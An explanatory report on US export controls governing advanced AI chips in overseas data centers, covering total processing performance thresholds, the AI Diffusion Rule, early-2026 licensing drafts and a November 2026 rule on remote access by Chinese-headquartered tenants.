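# Restrictions on AI data centers in third countries and their effect on global data center capacity

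## Controlled chips, data centers and the rules that connect them

The United States restricts exports of the advanced processors used to train and run AI models. Most AI data centers use processors designed by the US company Nvidia, so the restrictions let the US government influence who can equip a data center abroad and which customers it may serve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. From 2022 they mainly covered where chips went and who received them. The November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November, also covers people who use chips remotely. It requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for most shipments to five further countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop circumvention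 through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A third country is one that is neither the United States nor under a US arms embargo, such as Malaysia, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates.

One claim about these restrictions is that they reduce the supply of computing power outside the West. Another is that a worldwide shortage of data centers makes the restrictions costly to enforce. Both claims have consequences well beyond China, and judging them requires some knowledge of what a data center contains, who owns each part, and exactly what US law controls.

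### What an AI data center consists of

An AI data center consists mainly of chips, powered space and a network. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. Nvidia's are by far the most widely used for AI work, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers mount the chips in servers with ordinary processors and memory, and operators connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100, which has since become the standard chip for comparisons, with a fast link that could join up to 256 of them.

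Powered space is data center space with electricity and cooling connected, ready for chips. The industry measures it in megawatts because power is harder to supply than floor area. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, a large data center needs 100 megawatts or more, roughly as much as 75,000 homes. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. Amazon runs that site, at New Carlisle, for Anthropic.

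Several companies usually share a site. A chip seller or server maker supplies the hardware, an owner holds the building, a cloud operator installs servers and rents out computing power, and a tenant pays for space or computing power. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and the roles can also be divided further. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* lists separate parties for owning the building, guarding it, owning the hardware, handling digital security and using the computing power. For export control, the important difference is between a tenant that brings its own chips into rented space and a tenant that rents time on someone else's chips. Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement applies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, says in its *Methodology* that it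 sometimes does not know who uses a site even after a complete analysis of the building.

Megawatts and chip counts both measure capacity, and Epoch AI converts between them with two formulas:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs. The factor of 1.14 covers equipment outside the AI servers. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) adds cooling and other losses. Epoch AI sets it at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. An H100 alone draws at most 700 watts. To include the rest of the server and the surrounding equipment, Epoch AI uses a general factor of 1.74, taken from a newer Nvidia system, which brings the total to about 1.2 kilowatts per H100. So 10 megawatts of IT power can support about 8,200 H100s, and the whole facility needs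 12 to 14 megawatts.

The conversion between megawatts and computing power changes over time, however. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, while their power consumption has taken about 15 years to double. A megawatt therefore supports much more computing power with this year's chips than with those of 2022. The changing conversion also means that chips and powered space can run short separately, and whichever runs out first limits how much computing capacity can operate.

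### How US law reaches a building abroad

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to what goes inside a foreign data center, not to the building itself. A Malaysian developer can buy land, build a data hall and connect it to the grid without US approval. A controlled chip is an advanced AI processor, or a server containing one, that needs a US export license for some destinations, users or uses.

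The EAR can apply to these chips even though factories outside the United States produce most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100, for example. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR when it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or when the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that a company can break these rules with an item that never entered the United States. Whether an item that falls under the EAR needs a licence depends on its type, destination, user and use.

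The rules still apply after the first delivery. Suppose a server is shipped legally from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. If the owner sells it to a company in Indonesia, the shipment is a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as sending an item from one foreign country to another. If the owner sells it to another company in Malaysia, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) applies, because it covers any change of end user or end use within the same country. Either step can require a new licence.

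People who have never exported anything can also be liable. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service a controlled item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule covers almost anything that lenders and data center operators do with a chip during its working life.

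In 2023, BIS added a headquarters test to the rules, which treats a company as belonging to the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever it operates. The test covers companies from Macau and from Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia, therefore needs a licence for chips that a Malaysian firm there might import without one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS restated this in 2026, but added that genuine data center operators acting within the rules need not, for now, stop using chips they already have.

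In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to be suspicious if a data center cannot confirm that it has the electricity and cooling to run the chips it has ordered, because the chips may be going elsewhere. It also advised extra scrutiny of sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could train AI models for Chinese companies.

### Measuring chips: total processing performance

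To decide which chips to control, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the definition:

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

MAC TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers' figures already count both, so TPP equals the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

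Lockwood's technical reference on the H100 lists a peak of 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the TPP is the same. NVIDIA's datasheet advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, a speed-up BIS does not count.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips that have high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold, while its predecessor, the A100, barely passes it at 4,992. TPP is a rough measure of usefulness because it ignores the size and speed of a chip's memory, which AI work depends on heavily.

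Quantity limits apply to the combined TPP of many chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced, would have allowed most countries 790 million TPP. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates this with roughly 50,000 H100s, consistent with the arithmetic above. The table converts this and two other regulatory amounts to megawatts, again allowing 1.2 kilowatts per H100. The megawatt figures would be lower for newer chips.

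| Amount | TPP | H100s | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | 1 | 1.2 kilowatts |
| Computing power for embargoed-country companies above which the November 2026 rule applies | 12 million | 760 | 0.9 megawatts |
| Data center size at which BIS advises extra scrutiny | 130 million | 8,200 | 10 megawatts |
| Country cap for 2025–2027 in the AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 60 megawatts |

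Epoch AI's counts of "H100-equivalents" similarly give the number of H100s that would match a site's peak 8-bit performance.

### Why Chinese companies rent computing power abroad

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that AI models trained on such chips could help to design weapons and surveillance systems. The 2022 rule stopped exports of the A100 and H100, but it applied only to advanced chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical but had slower connections. The 2023 rule closed that gap and added the headquarters test, which stopped Chinese companies from avoiding the ban by having chips delivered to their own data centers in third countries.

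Direct sales to China have since become somewhat easier. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, so on paper a Chinese firm has a better chance of a licence for H200s in China than in a third country such as Malaysia.

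Renting out computing capacity was treated differently, under a BIS opinion that predated large language models. In 2008 a company asked whether export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask customers about their nationality. However, sending controlled software or non-public technical manuals to a customer would still be an export, and a provider who knew that the work would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programs would need a licence.

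BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a US server without downloading it. BIS found that no software is exported when a customer sends in data and gets results back, even if the customer is a foreign government.

Under the chip controls and these opinions, a Chinese company could not buy H100s for a data center in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips, in the same building, from a Malaysian owner. Such remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without owning or holding them, was legal so long as no other prohibition applied. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the November 2026 rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. Renting out computing power still does not count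 as an export, but the chips require a licence when a party to the shipment knows that the data center will serve such tenants on a large scale.

### What the two claims mean, and four kinds of cost

In the claim about supply, "computing power outside the West" can mean the capacity located in non-Western countries or the capacity that non-Western companies can use. Evidence of a change in one doesn't establish a change in the other, or in the world total. For example, if a data center in Johor replaces a Chinese tenant with an American one, Malaysia has as many working chips as before, but Chinese companies have fewer to rent. If the chips go to Texas instead, Malaysia loses capacity, but the world total may not change.

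The claim about enforcement runs together at least four costs, and a shortage of data centers does not affect them equally.

Administration is the time and money that companies and officials spend on licences and checks. A shortage of data centers does not make this work take longer. BIS estimated that its January 2026 rule would bring 100 more applications a year, each taking 29.7 minutes, but this covers only submitting the form. The checks that Morgan Lewis describes are a larger burden. They include tracing a customer's ultimate parent company and looking for evidence beyond the customer's signed assurance. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule, which had an interest in lighter rules, complained of steep compliance costs, and one warned that firms unsure of the law would refuse legal business to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow the 2022 rule,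 though it did simplify some provisions.

Lost or delayed capacity is computing power that would otherwise be running. Idle space or chips are a greater loss during a shortage, when others are waiting for them. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center costs $38 billion in capital per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion for the building, land and utilities and $26 billion for computing hardware. A finished building that is waiting for a chip licence therefore ties up about a third of the full investment. If another site uses the same chips in the meantime, the owner still takes a loss, but the loss to the world is much smaller.

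Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that controls push targeted countries both to develop alternatives and to find covert ways around the rules. Diversion means moving controlled chips, or access to them, to a prohibited user or place. Scarcity should make diversion more profitable, since a company that cannot rent legally will pay more for access when little is available. BIS would then need more investigators to get the same compliance.

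Diplomatic friction is the hardest of the four to quantify. US chip rules bind companies in countries that had no part in writing them, including countries friendly to the US. Rhodium Group observed that the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied to countries "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia".

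## Rules up to mid-2026: country caps, approved operators and licences

Between 2023 and mid-2026, BIS tried several ways of controlling who could equip a data center abroad. The legal texts are much better evidence of what rules a state can write than of how those rules affect capacity, because BIS never enforced the most ambitious scheme and the Commerce Department withdrew another while it was still a draft.

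### Country licences and approved operators

The 2022 controls covered shipments to China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also on its lists of close partners. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 contains countries that raise missile technology concerns. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates therefore needed licences, while Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil did not. For third countries in these groups, BIS would normally approve an application unless the buyer had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Buyers with headquarters in those places also needed licences in countries where no other buyer did. BIS could stop a shipment or attach conditions, but the rule did not limit how much a country could install.

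Companies had asked for more notice before new controls took effect. BIS replied that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. Any limit on data centers raises the same problem, because developers need years of warning to plan a site, but a long warning also lets the targeted companies buy early.

Data centers take in chips in batches and replace them every few years, so licensing each shipment suits them poorly. In October 2024 BIS therefore created data center validated end user status, a standing approval that let trusted operators receive chips without a separate licence for each delivery (Federal Register, 2024). The scheme covered countries where the chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo.

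Applicants had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, describe their security arrangements, and explain how much computing power each use required. They had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS twice a year. The host government also had to give the US government assurances about safe use of the technology, so a company could fail to qualify if the host government refused.

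BIS could also make approval conditional on the operator not supplying computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". Under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, renting out computing power was not an export, so the 2024 scheme relied on operators agreeing to limit whom they served in return for easier access to chips. BIS could therefore restrict remote access two years before the November 2026 rule, though only at data centers whose operators had applied.

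Approval made chips easier to obtain but harder to pass on. An approved operator could move chips between its own authorised sites within a country, but needed separate permission to transfer them to another company. If its building lost power or its main customer left, a nearby operator with spare space and power could not take over the servers without that permission.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

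In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) greatly expanded its export controls with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination, the buyer and the quantity. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most heavily trained closed models.

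The rule divided countries into three groups, which soon became known as tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten of the European Union's 27 members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Companies based in these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, after certifying that they would not pass the chips on or use them to train the largest models for outsiders. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries formed the bottom tier, where the existing restrictions stayed in place. All other countries, including Switzerland, Israel, India, Malaysia and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

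A data center in a middle-tier country had four main ways to get chips. The table converts their limits into H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, and into IT power, at 1.2 kilowatts per H100.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | H100s | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2 megawatts |
| Licence within the country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 60 megawatts |
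| Nationally approved operator, per company per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 385 megawatts |
| Universally approved operator | 7% of the company's own total in any one country | varies | varies |

The small-order exception was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses whose purchases were far too small to train a leading model. Exporters had to send the chips directly to the owner, not through a distributor. BIS defined the owner as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

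Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would normally grant it until the country reached its cap, and would refuse applications after that. If a government gave suitable security assurances, its country's cap could be raised to up to double, or 1,580 million TPP (about 100,000 H100s). Each application had to include a purchase order, and the licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four. A developer whose building was a year late might therefore have had to apply again, perhaps after other companies had used up the cap.

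Nationally approved operators had much higher limits. The route was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier, and the limit for 2027 converts as follows:

5,064,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 ≈ 320,000 H100s

320,000 H100s × 1.2 kilowatts ≈ 385 megawatts of IT power

With Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for cooling and other losses, the whole facility would need about 540 megawatts. The limit began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose eightfold in two years. BIS chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. Several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own limit, and their chips did not count toward the country cap.

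Universal approval was for companies based in the top tier, including the large US cloud providers. It let them build in many countries under a single authorisation, but limited how much of their computing power they could place abroad. They could place no more than 25% outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half at home. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 outside the United States, including up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries. Up to 70,000 of those could have been in Malaysia, which is more than the country's entire cap. Because the limits were shares of the company's total, building more at home would also have let it place more abroad.

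The country cap therefore mainly limited what companies without approved status could own, not the total computing power located in a country. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it, and neither did small orders or the chips of nationally approved operators. This matters for the claim that US restrictions reduce computing power outside the West, because on paper a middle-tier country could have gained a great deal of capacity under the rule, much of it owned by American companies. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, describe the rule as an attempt to route most purchases through a handful of US cloud companies.

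Approval also carried detailed security conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces from the rule's operative text. Sites had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Companies applying for national approval had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Although US jurisdiction covered the chips and not the building, an operator that wanted large numbers of them would have had to build and staff the site to US specifications.

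Operators also had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, so they could not easily fall back on Chinese suppliers if Washington later withdrew the authorisation. A universally approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. Construction usually takes longer than six months, so the notice period need not have delayed new buildings, but it would have slowed a company that wanted to move quickly into finished space.

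### Objections and the decision not to enforce

The countries in the middle tier included close partners of the United States. In January 2025 the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on some EU member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia, which had a commercial interest, said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. A related worry was that buyers would turn to other suppliers. In comments on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress had already passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

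BIS justified the caps in the rule itself, arguing that every export of advanced chips carried some risk of theft or diversion, even to a reputable buyer in an allied country. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, according to public reporting that BIS considered credible. BIS said the caps would limit such losses and give operators a reason to seek approval and accept the security conditions. It also pointed out that the rule put no new restrictions on using AI models over the internet, so people in capped countries could still benefit from the most advanced ones.

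That last argument addresses the concern about access to AI better than the concern about control over it. A company in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur could have used an American model much as before. A government that wanted its own companies to own large data centers would have needed US approval, and would have had to keep it for as long as it wanted new chips. The argument about diversion is stronger, but it supports security conditions more clearly than it supports any particular cap. BIS explained how it derived the limits for approved operators from the size of training clusters. It gave much less explanation for the country cap, which was the same for India and Iceland.

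The Trump administration sided with the critics and announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on companies and damage to relations with "dozens of countries". The same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting US chips train Chinese AI models. Despite the announcement's title, the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS removed most of it in November 2026.

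The country caps never took effect, so they provide no evidence of how caps affect capacity. BIS never refused a licence because a country had reached its limit, and no operator had to choose another country for that reason. The four months between publication and the announcement might show how companies prepared for caps they expected, but not how enforced caps affect capacity. Rapid construction in a middle-tier country after May 2025 doesn't show that lifting the caps caused it, since no cap had been enforced before then either. The rule does show that US officials were willing to limit data centers in friendly countries, and that they meant to leave American cloud companies plenty of room to build there.

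### Bargaining over chips in early 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The January 2026 rule carried out that announcement and covered chips below 21,000 TPP that also stayed under a limit on memory speed.

Two of its conditions are relevant to data centers elsewhere. The first gave US buyers priority for scarce chips. Exporters had to certify that their sales would not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from chips for them, and BIS limited shipments to China to half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. The second required exporters to list remote users from China and seven other places, so licence applications had to identify tenants.

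By March 2026 officials were considering another worldwide scheme. Alper and Nellis reported on 5 March that they had seen a draft with requirements that increased with the size of the installation:

- Fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a licence, unless the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that prevented linking them into a larger cluster.
- Up to 100,000 chips would require assurances from the buyer's government.
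- Up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by US export control officials.
- From 200,000 chips, the United States could demand security guarantees or investment in American AI data centers.

The market research firm TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, adds that the highest threshold applied to Nvidia's GB300 chips owned by one company in one country. By this account, Washington would require both strict security commitments and "matching" investment, though the draft set no ratio. Reuters described the two requirements as alternatives, so it is unclear how demanding the final terms would have been.

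The draft's threshold of 200,000 chips was high. That many chips need 240 megawatts of IT power even at the H100's 1.2 kilowatts per chip, and the GB300 uses more. This is at least four times the country cap in the AI Diffusion Rule when both are measured in megawatts, and the draft counted each company separately. But the draft had no general exemption for allies. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI chips.

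Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help the government address diversion. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration would use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the Biden approach. It said it was discussing how to formalise the model used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had promised to invest in the United States.

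Such a condition could affect world capacity differently from a cap, because money that a Gulf government spends on a data center in Texas still pays for computing power, although not at home. The effect on total capacity would depend on whether the investment would have happened anyway and whether there were enough chips and powered space for both projects.

The question was still open when a government website listed the draft as withdrawn on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the discussions as preliminary. On 16 March the Commerce Department's trade promotion agency launched the American AI Exports Program, which encourages foreign buyers to take complete packages of American AI technology. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the program as a separate, parallel initiative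 rather than simply a replacement for the draft.

### The gap for Chinese subsidiaries

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had created a legal problem. The 2023 headquarters test was originally in a section of the regulations on end uses. In January 2025 BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence requirement and left the part covering less powerful chips in the original section. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, it was no longer clear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence for the most powerful chips, although the rules for less powerful chips were clear.

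The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had applied throughout. It reasoned that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so was unaffected by the decision not to enforce the new parts of that rule. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also saw the document as more of a clarification than a new restriction. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

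Some sellers may have acted as if no licence was needed, whatever the law required. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one person in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap in about a year. Even 200,000 would equal the highest threshold in the March draft. But the estimate comes from a single unnamed source, and Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter setting out the requirement. If Nvidia complied, large purchases of its chips would have had to go through server makers or resellers that had received no such letter. Unclear rules therefore plausibly let Chinese companies expand abroad, but the estimate is not a reliable measure of how much.

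BIS let data centers that already had the chips keep operating. Its assurance to genuine operators covered using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips, but only "until further notice". This protected existing capacity at a time when replacing it would have been slow and expensive. However, BIS did not declare past purchases lawful, and it reminded companies how to report their own violations. Because it could withdraw the assurance at any time, lenders and tenants still had a reason to hesitate before signing long contracts at these sites.

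The guidance covered purchases and left renting alone, so Chinese companies could still be tenants in other companies' data centers.

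## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

The November 2026 rule limits Chinese companies' ability to rent data center capacity abroad by making a data center's access to chips depend partly on who its tenants are. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but BIS may revise it after a public comment period that runs to 19 January 2027. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

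Besides the remote-access requirement and the licences for five countries, the rule tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because a presidential order changed the official term.

### The remote-access requirement

A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a controlled chip if it knows the chip will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test. The requirement is in a new section of the regulations, § 744.24.

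The new requirement depends on where the customers have their headquarters. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, including in a close ally such as Japan. Some press accounts have this wrong, including the published summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), which places the data centers "in arms-embargoed nations". Chips going to those countries needed licences long before November.

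The rule covers access by customers headquartered in Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, not just China. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in that group as of January 2025, including Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. Because the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through its Singapore office. It can't easily use a middleman either, because the rule also covers indirect access.

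BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to check for any ownership or control by people in these places. This check is broader than the licence requirement. A Chinese minority shareholder alone does not make a Singaporean company meet the headquarters test, but an operator would have to look into the shareholding to confirm the company's ultimate parent.

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. A server maker that sees no sign of large Chinese tenants when it ships to a Thai cloud company doesn't need a licence under § 744.24 if such a tenant arrives a year later. The obligation then rests with whoever controls the chips.

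According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement covers advanced AI chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also covers a class of less powerful data center chips. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* defines this class by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. A chip belongs to the class if it has a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

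Under § 744.24, a controlled chip stays controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger system, however little of the system's value it represents. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. Export rules often ignore controlled American parts that make up only a small part of a foreign product's value, but § 744.24 sets no minimum share.

BIS will review applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips in a third country. BIS also mentions no performance limit for rented chips in its explanation of the rule, whereas its January rule offers case-by-case review of sales to China only for chips below 21,000 TPP, about the level of the H200. On paper, a Chinese company that wants licensed access to something faster than an H200 therefore has its best chance by renting abroad. But case-by-case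 review leaves BIS free to approve nearly every application or almost none.

### How much computing power counts as significant

The threshold of 12 million TPP converts to H100s and megawatts as follows:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

760 H100s × 1.2 kilowatts ≈ 0.9 megawatts of IT power

Including cooling and other losses, the building needs 1.1 to 1.3 megawatts to run the chips. They fill about 95 standard eight-chip servers, a small fraction of a large data center.

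BIS has used higher figures for other purposes. In 2025 it advised extra scrutiny of sites above 10 megawatts, about eleven times the new threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for small orders, which Kelley Drye describes as posing no significant national security risk, was also more than twice the new threshold. However, that allowance was for ordinary buyers, while the threshold is for companies that BIS is trying to prevent from getting any advanced chips.

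A fixed TPP threshold also becomes stricter in practice as chips improve. It takes about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s, or 570 chips rated at 21,000 TPP to reach 12 million TPP. If performance keeps doubling about every 1.4 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit work, the number of new chips a tenant can rent below the threshold will halve at about the same rate. The tenant would still get the same nominal computing power, but a contract for a fixed number of chips could exceed the threshold when the operator replaces old servers with new ones.

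The rule is less clear about whether the threshold applies to each tenant separately or to all tenants from embargoed countries combined. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" that meets the headquarters test, but its summary refers to "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s at one site. Each uses 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 15.8 million is above it. An operator in that position would be taking a risk by assuming that the threshold applies to each tenant separately.

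### Linked data centers

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" combined, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be purely digital, so the buildings need not be near each other. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Tokyo from one integrated cloud service, it uses 12.6 million TPP, which puts the operator over the threshold even though neither site exceeds it alone.

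The method of adding up linked sites matters most to large cloud companies, whose data centers routinely back each other up. An ordinary internet connection presumably isn't enough for two sites to be counted together, because they must also operate as a unified whole. But cloud companies sell that kind of integration, and they may find it hard to show where one linked group ends and the next begins. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

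### Effects on the site's other tenants

If one tenant exceeds the threshold, every later shipment of controlled chips to the site appears to need a licence. BIS requires a licence for chips "destined for use in data centers" that provide significant computing power to the companies concerned. This condition applies to the data center as a whole, so the chips in a shipment need not serve the Chinese tenant.

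A Japanese operator might plan to install 10,000 H100s at a new site, with 9,000 for Japanese customers and 1,000 for a Chinese company. The Chinese company's share would be 15.8 million TPP, so a seller that knows the plan would need a BIS licence for all 10,000 chips. If the operator cut that share to 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, the seller would not need a licence under § 744.24 for any chips in the order.

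Moving the Chinese tenant to a different, unlinked site could reduce the number of chips that need a licence. In the example, the operator would need a licence for the 1,000 chips at the second site but not for the 9,000 at the first. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating customers this way. Dividing the tenants within the building, for example with separate rooms or networks, would not obviously help, because they would still be in the same data center.

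Cloud companies pool their equipment so that one customer can use capacity another has left idle. An operator that separates its sites loses some of that flexibility and may have to duplicate staff, spare parts and network equipment. No one has yet measured these effects under the rule, but they could reduce usable computing power even if BIS refuses no licences. The simplest alternative for many operators would be to turn away large Chinese customers, which would change who uses the chips without reducing the number of chips.

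### Later changes of use

A data center can also come under § 744.24 long after its chips arrive. Suppose a Thai operator bought 5,000 H100s for local customers, and a Chinese company later asks to rent 1,000 of them. Even though the chips don't move, the change of end use counts as a transfer, so the operator must get a licence before the service begins. The requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase, such as a company that bought the servers second-hand.

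Operators therefore have to keep checking who owns their customers. If a Chinese company bought a Singaporean tenant, for instance, the tenant would have a Chinese ultimate parent, and the operator could exceed the threshold without signing a new contract.

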